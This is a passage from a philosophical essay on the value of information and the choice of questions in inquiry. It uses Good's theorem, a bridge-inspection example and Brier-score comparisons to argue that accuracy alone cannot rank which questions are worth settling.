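We can also value an answer by the decisions it improves. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects free evidence to make its decisions worse. Let U(a, h) be the value of taking action a if hypothesis h is true. Without more evidence, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. If it first learns an answer e, it can pick the best action for that answer, so

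Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) U(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) U(a, h).

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The difference between the two sides is the *value of information*.

Suppose a county thinks a bridge has a 20 percent chance of being unsound. Opening the bridge is worth 10 if it is sound and −30 if it isn't, and keeping it closed is worth 0. Without an inspection, opening it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. After a conclusive inspection, the county would open the bridge only if it was sound, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The inspection is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

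Now suppose the bridge is the only road to a hospital, so that keeping it closed is worth −40. The county would open it even if the inspection found it unsound, so the inspection is worth nothing. The credence and the information gain of 0.72 bits about whether the bridge is sound are the same in both cases.

Good's theorem assumes that collecting the evidence uses no resources and doesn't affect the outcome, and that the agent expects to update correctly and act on the result. The first assumption fails for an agent with limited time, because each question it asks displaces another. The theorem also doesn't rank questions, because it shows only that asking one that meets these assumptions never lowers the agent's expected utility. To rank them, the agent needs the values U(a, h), which its credences don't determine.

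### Reversing the ranking

Besides good credences, each of these scores has needed a list of questions, a set of hypotheses or the stakes of a decision. We can test whether this is unavoidable by comparing two policies on the 200 questions about the bridge design. Two agents start with the calibrated credences used before, 0.9 on each strength question and 0.4 on each corrosion question. One settles all 100 strength questions and the other settles all 100 corrosion questions. Both remain calibrated and coherent, and the logical induction criterion allows either order.

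After that, only the open questions carry an expected Brier penalty, of 0.24 for each corrosion question and 0.09 for each strength question. If corrosion questions have a weight of 1 and strength questions a weight of w, the expected totals are:

| Weight of strength questions | Penalty after settling strength | Penalty after settling corrosion | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 24 | 9 | Corrosion |
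| w = 3 | 24 | 27 | Strength |

The ranking reverses when the weight w passes 24/9, or about 2.7. If we measure the remaining uncertainty in bits instead, the ranking reverses at about 2.1. So at w = 2.4 the two measures rank the policies differently, even though each comes from a proper score.

The same trick works for any two policies that each settle an uncertain question the other leaves open. A policy wins when nearly all the weight is on a question that only it settles. The trick fails only when one policy settles everything the other does and more, because then no positive weights can favour the policy that settles less. So accuracy gives a partial ranking, but agents with the same limited time will rarely differ in that way.

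Giving every question equal weight is still a choice about how much each topic counts. If someone splits every strength question into three similar ones, strength counts three times as much. Criteria for belief quality can't determine the weights either, because they use only the credences, the answers and the logical relations between claims. Suppose an agent has the same credences about corrosion as about dust motes, with the same pattern of true answers and the same logical relations. Swapping the two topics would not change the agent's calibration, its accuracy or the bets available against it.

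But connections between questions can narrow the disagreement. If one answer about a furnace would settle thirty questions about steel, it is worth more than an isolated answer under most reasonable weights. An agent can recognise this from its credences alone. However, someone who cares only about the isolated question can still rank it first without inconsistency.

### Do some questions matter for purely epistemic reasons?

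One might object that the weights could come from within the theory of knowledge. Goldbach's conjecture seems more worth settling than the number of rivets in a bridge, even to someone who will never use either answer. Talbot's distinction between interesting and boring topics is compatible with this view, since he leaves open whether interest is purely epistemic or partly practical, and whether the same topics are interesting to everyone. If the objection is right, choosing a question isn't always a practical matter. But the weights would still be an addition to accuracy, since a credence about rivets can be just as accurate as one about Goldbach's conjecture.

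Philosophers who study the norms of inquiry ask a related question about how rules for believing fit with rules for investigating. An online exchange from the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* discusses a norm, considered by Jane Friedman, that one may form a belief whenever it is justified. This norm would permit an engineer inspecting a cable to form thousands of justified beliefs about the passing traffic, but if she formed them all, she wouldn't finish the inspection. A norm for inquiry as an activity would have to require her to ignore the traffic.

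One participant in the exchange uses "inquiry" in a different sense from Friedman. For this participant, inquiry aims at certainty about whether propositions are true, and it uses sources of knowledge such as observation and testimony. By that standard, settling a question about the traffic is as much of a success as settling one about the cable.

If epistemic norms tell the engineer only what to believe given her evidence, and practical norms tell her where to look, then pure curiosity has to count as a practical aim, because a mathematician working on a useless conjecture has the same kind of reason to ignore the traffic. Carr suggests a similar division for concepts, doubting that inventing one on purpose is an epistemic act at all. Whether we call the choice of question epistemic or practical, a rule like "do what it takes to settle your question" applies only once the inquirer has a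 question, and it applies equally well to trivial questions, such as how many dust motes there are.
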